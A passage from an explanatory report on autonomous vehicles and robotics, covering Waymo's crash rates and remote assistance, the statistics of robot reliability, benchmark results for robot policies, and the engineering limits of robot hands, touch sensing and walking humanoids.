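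Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early days, and responded with a software update that tells the cars about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. It also said it would expand its training for police and firefighters, 25,000 of whom had already learned how to deal with its cars. Brooks objected that this training shifts the company's problems onto people who will already be busy in a disaster. The update may well have solved the problem of dark traffic lights, but Waymo's cars keep meeting other situations they are not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July 2026, they contributed to hours of traffic jams as crowds gathered for the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

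Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help "every few miles". That is close to the rate The New York Times reported for Cruise in 2023, once every two and a half to five miles. Waymo's rate seems to be far lower. Its remote staff helped at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, or four for every 100 rides. The figure counts stops, so it may leave out help that a car received while moving. The rate per mile was unchanged from the second quarter.

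### Crashes per mile

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have to tell the federal safety regulator about crashes that a person might never report. Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes, including a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS.

IIHS dealt with this by sorting the companies' reports by hand. Its researchers collected reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes on public roads. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag had gone off, but not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving with nobody at the wheel.

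Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so it was the only one whose rate they could calculate:

Waymo: 64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.3 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 crashes / 222 billion miles = 4.1 per million miles

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had around two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the percentage greatly.

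The table lists the main comparisons. The studies by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, and their 2025 study is the newest in the table that had clearly passed peer review. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the insurance study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The last row comes from safety data that Waymo calculates with methods from the peer-reviewed papers and publishes on its website.

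| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
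| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians |
| Waymo, data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The best reason to believe Waymo's figures is that IIHS got nearly the same result for injury crashes (81%, against Waymo's 82%) using different rules for choosing crashes and a different estimate of the human crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides another check, which doesn't need mileage because it compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. Its results are consistent with the large reduction in crashes at junctions that Kusano and colleagues found.

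Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. Up to June 2026, its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 the company would expect of human drivers. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The reduction may be smaller because the counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

The percentages for single cities depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo gives its reduction in injury crashes as 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, although its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The difference comes from the estimated rate for human drivers, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo weights the baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most, which is sensible because crowded streets have more crashes,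 but it makes the result depend on a model.

Another limit is that the human baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they don't show that Waymo is safer than an alert, sober driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurance study comes closest to a stricter test by comparing Waymo with people driving the newest cars, and it still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The baselines are also limited to ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow. IIHS left out freeways because Waymo did not use them during the study period, and the freeway incidents of 2026 are a reason not to assume that the results apply to freeways.

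Waymo has not yet driven far enough to establish a precise rate for fatal crashes. At the average American rate, there would be only three or four deaths over the distance it has covered. Crash statistics also leave out blocked junctions and delayed fire engines, which are among the problems city officials complain about most.

### Who was right

The optimists in the industry were right about capability. Cars can drive themselves through busy American cities with nobody aboard who could take over. Brooks did not expect such a service before 2032. His prediction may still be technically correct because remote staff help the cars, but he underestimated what the cars could do by themselves.

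Almost everyone got the date wrong. Many executives were too early by five years or more, as were Iagnemma and, in 2015, Urmson. Pratt's forecast was the best of those described here, but it had a ten-year window and named no city. Roboticists running self-driving projects were evidently still prone to optimism, while Brooks, who was not running one, predicted too late a date.

Companies promised that their cars would crash less than human drivers. Waymo's cars now do on ordinary city streets, but Cruise's did not, and there is too little public data to judge Tesla or Zoox. Brooks's 2018 list contains no prediction about crash rates, so these results don't count for or against him.

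The skeptics were right about scale by a wide margin. In 2018 Waymo planned to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within a few years, which it said would be enough for a million trips a day. In September 2026 it had about a fifth as many cars and gave perhaps 90,000 rides a day. Its total driverless mileage by June of that year was less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in one year.

It is unclear whether Waymo is profitable, because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish Waymo's profits separately. Some costs are falling. Waymo puts the hardware for its latest self-driving system at under $20,000 per vehicle, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. In China, Pony.ai said in late 2025 that its newest robotaxis in Guangzhou were earning enough to cover their running costs and depreciation, though not the company's research.

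Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money, but judging by Waymo's California figures, it may matter less than he expects. Waymo's remote staff there dealt with about 1,760 stops a day in the third quarter. If each took three minutes, four people on duty around the clock could have handled the average load for more than 2,000 cars. Waymo needs more staff than that for busy hours and emergencies, and it also pays people to clean, charge and rescue the cars. But even several times as many remote staff would cost far less than a driver in every car. Empty miles look like a bigger problem, since Waymo's cars now drive almost two miles for every mile a passenger pays for.

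## Why a working demonstration is far from a dependable robot

Self-driving cars could cross a city years before any company let them carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Many roboticists expect a similar delay for machines that cook, clean or pack boxes, because a robot that can do a task may still fail too often to be useful. Their case is partly arithmetic and partly a judgement about how quickly failure rates fall, on which the evidence is mixed.

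### How errors compound

As with the eight tasks at the DARPA finals, the chances of success multiply. If a robot completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

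Cooking a meal can easily take a hundred small steps. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would still spoil almost two meals in three.

Speed has a similar effect. At 1,000 picks an hour, a robot with 99.9% success fails once an hour on average, and a warehouse with fifty of them has a failure every 72 seconds. That speed is realistic. *Humanoid robots sort over 1,000 parcels per hour* (闫, 2026) describes humanoids from the Beijing company Robot Era working at such a rate. Whether a customer can tolerate one failure an hour depends on the consequences of each failure.

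The formula treats any error as failure of the whole task, but a robot that drops a spoon can often pick it up again. If the robot notices every failed step and gets one more try with the same 99% chance, each step succeeds 1 − 0.01² = 99.99% of the time. The robot then completes a hundred-step task 99% of the time instead of 37%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them, and *p*ⁿ is a poor forecast for any robot that recovers well.

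Retries help much less if the robot cannot undo the mistake. If one failure in ten is permanent, such as a smashed glass, even unlimited retries leave about a 90% chance of completing the hundred steps. Retries also do little if the robot fails for the same reason each time, as it might with a transparent cup it keeps misjudging. Switching to another company's policy may not help either. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five policies, some with very different designs, and found that they tended to fail in the same ways.

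The same researchers point out that recognising whether an attempt succeeded is easier than carrying it out, which is encouraging for automatic recovery. But few tests measure recovery. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compared four policies on a cheap robot arm, found that unstable execution was a dominant source of failure and recommended scoring recovery separately from success.

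### How many trials it takes to prove reliability

A robot with failure rate *f* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *f* with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small. Conversely, after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 trials if the robot fails once.

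Published tests are much smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. A robot that fails one time in seven could still succeed in all 20 trials.

The time needed to run 3,000 trials depends on the task. A robot that makes 1,000 picks an hour needs three hours. One that cooks dinner once a day would need more than eight years, although a hundred such robots could finish in a month. Strictly speaking, engineers have to restart the count whenever they change the policy.

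In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used this method to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the shortest possible test was

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. The table gives their results for different kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence.

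| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

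A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling the technology, companies could not prove by test-driving alone that their cars would kill fewer people than human drivers.

That has held up, since Waymo's cars have carried the public for years without driving far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. But the required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is far larger than 20%, so it showed up well before the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% advantage.

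### The long tail

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the work to come. Three thousand successful picks of the same box in the same lighting provide little evidence about other boxes. Real workplaces have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a robot is dependable.

In November 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot had six humanoids staff a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. During the night the cleaning robot came across a full trash can, left its route and ended up outside the store, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). Full trash cans are common, and a list of everything else that can be slightly wrong in a shop at night would be very long.

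A made-up example shows why more data on common situations helps so little. Suppose a robot faces 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in a million picks, so that together they affect one pick in a hundred. Suppose also that the robot never fails on ordinary picks, always fails on an odd kind it has not met, and learns each kind perfectly from one example.

| Picks in the training data | Odd situations included | Remaining failure rate |
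|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.90% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.37% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.05% |

About 99,000 of the first 100,000 picks are ordinary and teach the robot nothing it needs. Doubling the total to 200,000 lowers the failure rate only from 0.90% to 0.82%. Real conditions are worse because some rare situations are far rarer than others. The robot meets the more frequent ones first, and then its progress slows.

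Engineers can speed this up by deliberately staging unusual situations. A good policy may also cope with a new situation because it resembles familiar ones. The main disagreement behind the reliability argument is how well robot policies generalise in this way, which a polished video cannot settle.

### What a video can hide

A demonstration video can mislead in several ways:

- **Chosen takes.** Newman warns that viewers may be seeing the one success in 100 attempts. A robot that works only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one good take in 50 tries. James Vincent, a journalist who toured humanoid factories, told Science Friday that companies edit or present many of their videos selectively.
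- **Speed.** An editor can speed up a slow robot. The best policies in Arkhangelskiy's tests took about seven times as long as a person operating the same arm, so at seven times normal speed they would seem to keep up.
- **Teleoperation.** When Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt, viewers noticed a hand slipping into the frame. It belonged to the person controlling the robot, Quartz reported.
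- **Arranged scenes.** The makers choose the objects, the lighting and the starting positions. Even Zhan, who invests in robot companies, said that viral videos do not show whether a robot can work in an uncontrolled environment, according to Gordon (2025), in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*.

An honest, unedited video can mislead too. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. He added that many startups "kind of prey on that" to raise money. Agility competes with those startups for investors, but people do make the mistake he describes.

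### What careful tests have found

The most rigorous large test so far is Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behavior model is a single policy trained on many tasks, here using about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. The researchers gave such models some extra training on each task, then compared them with policies trained on that task alone. They ran about 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The robot operators did not know which policy they were testing, and they used an overlaid photograph to put the objects back in the same places each time.

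Training on many tasks helped. When setting a breakfast table, the large model did better with 15% of the task's demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The data explanation of Moravec's paradox predicts this kind of reduction in the data needed. The large models also handled change better. In simulation, they clearly outperformed single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the researchers altered those conditions.

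Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the large model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never moved from its starting position. The Toyota team made the tasks hard enough for about half of the attempts to fail, because this makes policies easier to compare. The absolute rates therefore reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the ability of the robots.

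Arkhangelskiy, who works at Positronic Robotics, tested four publicly available policies on a simpler job. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He trained each policy on the same 13 hours of demonstrations and ran about 600 trials. The operator again did not know which policy was in control.

| Controller | Average time per object, with failures counted as 240 seconds | Trials stopped for safety |
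|---|---|---|
| Person teleoperating the arm | 10.5 seconds | Not given |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77 seconds | 4.2% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 78 seconds | 4.2% |
| ACT | 101 seconds | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 166 seconds | 18.6% |

The best three placed an object within 30 seconds only 44% to 51% of the time. The person used the same arm and gripper, so the hardware doesn't explain the gap. *RoboWits* suggested the same in simulation, and Arkhangelskiy's result extends this to a real gripper, at least for moving objects between bins.

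A small change in setup, whether the camera and bin were on the same side or opposite sides, changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Three different policies came first, depending on the measure. Arkhangelskiy used each policy's standard training settings, so a company that tuned one for this job would probably get better results.

Other independent tests in 2026 gave lower figures. *VLA-REPLICA* tested seven models in over 800 trials on inexpensive equipment. ACT, a method from 2023, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. It folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions, but in none of five under unfamiliar conditions. Five attempts are too few to judge a single task, but the overall drop fits Toyota's finding.

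*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* is a harder test, because the policies got no training on its tasks. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. They did worst when they had to reason about hidden objects. Success fell below 20% when something covered or blocked the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. The policies could not use what they had seen earlier, so none could keep track of an object after it went out of sight, which a household robot needs to do whenever someone closes a drawer.

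### Long runs

Robots that repeat one task in a fixed place do far better. In June 2026, several AgiBot robots worked on the quality-inspection stage of an electronics production line for six days, on a public livestream. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026) reported 17,625 units in just over 64 hours of work, with a success rate of 99.99%. That implies one or two failures. If each unit counts as an independent trial, this shows with 95% confidence that the robots were more than 99.9% reliable at this job. The report does not define a failure or mention whether staff stepped in.

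Figure's humanoids sorted packages at the company's headquarters. Adcock said they had handled more than 30,000 in about a day with "zero failures", according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the failure rate below one in 10,000. But this estimate depends on what Figure counted as a failure, since a robot can move a package and still leave its barcode facing away from the scanner.

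The company then extended the run to 200 hours. The robots took turns because a battery lasts about four hours, so the run is weaker evidence of how long one machine can keep going. In an earlier ten-hour contest, a robot averaged 2.83 seconds per package and a human intern 2.79, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Figure had prepared its robot for this one job, which probably explains much of why it was faster than the slow policies in Arkhangelskiy's tests.

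The results from AgiBot's convenience store were weaker, although the company chose the store and ran the event. The six robots completed 1,730 tasks, but 683 were greetings. Only four of the six passed the assessment. The cleaning robot failed, and so did the robot patrolling the shelves, which did not restock quickly enough. The robots made 147 coffees, and even if every one was perfect, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. TechSpot noted that the company did not disclose whether people had helped the robots.

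Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, concludes from such runs that repetitive work in a controlled setting is "largely solved" and that robots stop because of unplanned obstacles. The first claim is too strong for work that requires dexterity, but the second fits the evidence. He advises buyers to ask how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

### How quickly reliability can improve

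Optimists reply that robots can start work before they are dependable and become dependable through reinforcement learning on the job. A robot records its attempts and their results, and engineers train the policy to favor what succeeded. These recordings are especially useful because they include the robot's failures, which human demonstrations rarely do.

A fleet also meets rare situations sooner. In the long-tail example, one robot making 1,000 picks an hour would take four months of continuous work to reach three million picks, while a thousand robots would take three hours.

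Remote help lets companies use robots that aren't yet dependable. When a robot gets stuck, a person can take over and finish the pick, so the customer sees a delay instead of a failure. Engineers can then train the robot's control policy on the recording.

This is a good answer for a robot that can detect when it is stuck. It helps much less when a robot wanders out of a shop without asking for help, or has already dropped the glass. Companies also have to deploy many robots before a fleet can learn quickly, and a fleet that sorts parcels learns little about working in kitchens.

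In his 2025 talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks gave a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years, so failures fall only tenfold per decade. He based the rule on experience and did not publish data for it.

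Xiaomi has reported much faster progress. The success rate of the humanoids in its electric car factory rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% by July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). That cut the failure rate almost fivefold in four months. At that pace the robots would reach 99.9% by about March 2027, but progress will probably slow, because engineers fix the most frequent failures first. The company did not disclose how many parts the robots sorted in their eight-hour shift, so outsiders cannot calculate how certain the figures are.

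Even so, Xiaomi's figures and AgiBot's factory run are evidence that Brooks's rule predicts progress that is too slow for narrow, repetitive work. He could reply that his rule counts from the first laboratory demonstration, and that robots were picking up parts in laboratories decades ago. That would reconcile the AgiBot result with the first part of his rule, but it would not explain how failures fell fivefold in four months.

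The measured gains in housework are much less informative. Figure is paying people a billion dollars over a year to film themselves doing chores. One month in, it reported a sixfold increase in its robots' success at chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the robots must have started below 17%. A sixfold gain could mean going from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and only the second would bring a home robot close to the point where it makes sense to measure reliability in nines (99%, 99.9% and so on).

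## Hands, touch and actuators as limits on dexterity

Practice can make a robot more reliable only if its hands are capable of the task and its sensors can detect what is going wrong. Brooks thinks today's humanoids fall short on both. When he published his essay on dexterity in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were both planning to train their humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. He argued in four steps that this would not work:

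1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put each kind of signal into a suitable form.
2. Nobody has developed such a form for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Video of hands leaves touch out, so companies that rely on it are collecting the wrong data.

A reader asked whether robots might still be useful if they worked at half human speed. Brooks replied that speed was not the issue, and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." Within three months, a robot company had tested part of this claim.

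### Engineered front ends

In end-to-end learning, a single network learns to map input to output, with no hand-designed steps in between. Brooks first argues that the input was never really raw.

Speech recognition software typically boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures each slice's energy in each frequency band. Much of this comes from twentieth-century telephone engineers, who had to work out which parts of a voice a listener needs. For images, software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid. A convolutional network then checks the whole grid for the same small patterns, so it can recognise a cat wherever it appears in the image. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words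 or parts of words. English needs roughly 50,000 of them, and GPT-3 turned each one into 12,288 numbers.

This history is accurate, but it doesn't show that learning fails without such a front end. Since about 2020, many image networks have dropped most of the convolutional structure, and some speech systems learn directly from the sound wave. Brooks acknowledges that the numbers representing each token are also learned. A missing front end for touch might therefore mean only that robots need more data.

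His second point is more worrying for the robot companies. People recorded sound and pictures for generations before anyone trained a network on them, because they wanted to hear and see things from other times and places. Nobody has had a similar reason to record touch, and there is no standard way to store it or play it back.

### Touch in the human hand

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shapes and textures. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, or the stretching of the skin. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Muscles and tendons also have sensors, which measure stretch and tension.

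Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match around between her fingers. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

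The films show one person who had relied on touch all her life and had no time to adapt. One of Brooks's readers argued that someone who loses a sense will struggle with skills learned through it, but that a machine could learn the same skills from other signals. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from other people's and far below what factory work or nursing requires. He said he had no objection to robots using other kinds of sensor, only to the idea that ordinary colour cameras would be enough.

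His best example is reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Better eyesight would not help a person do that.

### Motors, gears and tendons

Most industrial robots do not have jointed fingers. The two-fingered gripper, whose jaws slide together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Jointed fingers can do more, but they need many motors in a small space.

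A motor small enough to fit inside a finger spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force. Gears exchange speed for torque. Ignoring friction, a 100:1 gearbox makes the joint turn a hundred times more slowly than the motor, with a hundred times the torque. If a tiny motor produces 0.001 newton-metres of torque at 10,000 revolutions per minute, this gearbox would turn the joint at 100 revolutions per minute with 0.1 newton-metres of torque, which gives a force of 2 newtons at a fingertip 5 centimetres from the joint.

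| Gear ratio | Force at the fingertip | Time to bend 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 2 newtons (the weight of about 200 grams) | 0.15 seconds |
| 500:1 | 10 newtons (the weight of about 1 kilogram) | 0.75 seconds |

The stronger finger is slower and gives less when pushed. An outside push has to spin the motor backwards through the gears, and the motor's contribution to the joint's inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio, so it is 25 times greater at 500:1 than at 100:1. If a stiff finger bumps into a table, the shock passes to its gears, whereas a finger that gives can take the bump without breaking anything.

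Designers can put the motors elsewhere, but every arrangement has a cost. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, compares the main ones:

- **Motors in the fingers or palm** can move each joint separately and are easy to control, but they get hot and produce modest force. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a $600 tendon hand, adds that they make a hand bulky.
- **Linkages**, which are small rigid rods, make a hand strong, durable and cheap. But typically six motors drive eleven or twelve joints, so several joints have to move together.
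- **Tendons** are cables that run from motors in the forearm, much as in a person. They allow light fingers with many joints, but cables rub, stretch and go slack.

Slack and friction also make it hard to tell where a finger is. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the tendon-driven Faive Hand, which estimated its joint angles from the length of its tendons. It could not turn a cube around in its fingers outside simulation, and its makers blamed poor angle measurements, especially during contact. Moving the motors into the forearm doesn't eliminate their weight either. A hand with all its motors in the palm can weigh a quarter as much as a tendon-driven hand and its forearm combined.

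Roboticists disagree about how many joints a hand needs. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 independently driven joints achieved 15% to 38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15, with little benefit beyond 23. Xiaomi has a commercial interest in this result because it makes a 21-joint hand, although most other expensive hands now have about 20 driven joints too. But Pei also cites a review of 125 papers, which concluded that copying the human hand does not help a robot move objects within its grasp.

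### Strength, price and wear

The table shows what some current hands offer. Most of the figures come from the makers, who measure strength in different ways.

| Hand | Design | Independent drives | Strength | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | Tendons | 20 | Not given | Over $100,000 |
| Wuji Hand | Motors in the hand | 20 | About 15 newtons at the fingertip | About $16,000 |
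| Unitree Dex5-S | Motors in the hand | 22 | Not given | About $6,500 |
| Linkerbot O6 | Linkages | 6 | Over 3 kilograms per finger | About $930 |
| Aero Hand Open | Tendons | 7 | Not given | $314 in parts |

*Ruka-v2* (2026) notes that the complicated design of the Shadow hand, the first commercial tendon-driven hand, makes it hard to repair. Robot hands have become much cheaper, and university laboratories can now build one for a few hundred dollars. Motors account for about two-thirds of the parts cost of *Aero Hand Open* (2026).

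A robot hand can form many grips and still be weak. BiDexHand, a university design, can form all 33 grips on a standard list, but its fingertips reach only 2.14 newtons on average. The hand in *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) forms the same 33 grips and reaches 29 newtons, although slack in its tendons is still a problem. A light hand with many joints can therefore now have strong fingertips.

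Making a hand that stays strong over time is harder. Fingers are levers, and the small parts near the joints carry much more force than the fingertip applies. If a tendon passes 1 centimetre from a joint's axis, it has to pull with 50 newtons to produce 10 newtons at a fingertip 5 centimetres away. The tendon rubs against its guides under this kind of load in every grasp. Each grasp also bends the wires to the fingertip sensors and scrapes the skin against the object.

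Pei says that ORCA, a low-cost tendon-driven hand whose joints pop out under stress instead of breaking, ran for 10,000 cycles without failure. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that in ORCA's durability test, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires snapped on three fingers after about 4,500 to 7,000. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so at that rate the skin would start to degrade within half a day.

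Commercial hands last longer. Makers of the leading ones rate them for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, which is one to two months of warehouse work:

300,000 cycles / 10,000 a day = 30 days

500,000 cycles / 8,000 a day ≈ 63 days

Pei warns against inferring replacement dates from such figures, because makers use different loads and definitions of failure. The Aero hand survived more than 400,000 cycles of simply opening and closing, but companies that build hands into robots reported that some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram load. Pei thinks industry will need hands that last for millions of cycles and have parts that staff can swap quickly.

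Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough robustness, force or lifetime for real industrial use. He seems to be right about lifetime, but his claim about force is more doubtful, and companies do use simple linkage hands for industrial picking. The Chinese maker Inspire reportedly shipped more than 10,000 hands in 2025. However, the hands proven to survive a year of work are not the ones that move most like human hands.

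### How robots sense touch

Electronic skins contain a grid of small sensors. In the cheapest kind, pressure changes a material's electrical resistance. Other kinds measure a change in capacitance (the ability to store electric charge) or the movement of a tiny magnet. In camera-based sensors, a camera inside the finger films a soft pad from behind, and software works out the contact from how the pad deforms. Camera-based sensors give the finest detail and are good at detecting slip.

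Camera-based touch sensors count against Brooks's second premise because they turn touch into images, and engineers already have good front ends for images. But these sensors don't share a common format, so a recording from one kind is hard to use with another. Pei calls this a major obstacle to sharing touch data between hands.

Current robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. Xiaomi's has 1,500 sensing points and one from PaXini has 1,140, each less than a tenth of the human number. Some robot hands are very sensitive, though. Sanctuary AI reports that its hand can detect a force of 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram.

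A robot may not need the 17,000 touch receptors of a human hand. In one experiment that Pei describes, researchers cut the number of sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. But touch seems to help. Another team found that camera-based sensors in the fingertips raised success by 25% on average.

### Tesla's trouble with Optimus

Tesla has faced most of these problems at once. Drew reports in *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* that some nearly complete Optimus robots sat unused in 2025 because they had no hands or lower forearms. Electrek reported that Tesla had also told suppliers about overheating joint motors, hands that could not carry much, and transmission parts that wore out quickly.

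By August 2026, Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, roughly ten times as many as a few months earlier, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* and accounts of it elsewhere. But workers had to fit more than 100 screws and other small parts manually in each hand and forearm, Gil (2026) wrote in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*. The hands were not durable enough for sustained use, and some of their touch sensors were unreliable. For next year's model, Tesla plans to put the sensors in a replaceable "sensing glove", so that a failed sensor doesn't mean a new hand.

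Musk explained part of the difficulty on the October earnings call. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and a robot's skin cannot heal, as Lambert reported. The gears in Optimus also still raise reliability concerns.

Most of Tesla's Optimus robots stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the version in production is not the one Tesla plans to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests. A company can therefore build hundreds of humanoids before it has a hand good enough for customers. But Tesla's struggle doesn't show that the problem will last ten years, because Tesla has improved the design quickly and has plenty of money to keep trying.

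### Why walking robots endanger people nearby

Brooks's essay separately argues against legs. A humanoid caring for an old person has to work within reach of them, but Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size robot that is walking.

Human legs are springy, and tendons store energy from one step for the next. Humanoid robots usually have stiff legs and use powerful motors to correct every wobble. These corrections add energy, which the legs release by pushing against the ground when the robot stays upright. If it falls anyway, that energy can swing its legs into whatever is in the way.

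Small humanoids seem harmless, but the danger grows quickly with size. Suppose an engineer makes a robot *s* times larger in every direction from the same materials. Its mass *m* grows with its volume, so by a factor of *s*³. Its centre of mass, at height *h*, is also *s* times higher. With *g* for the strength of gravity, the energy of a fall is

*E* = *mgh*, which grows as *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴

| Height | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
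|---|---|---|---|
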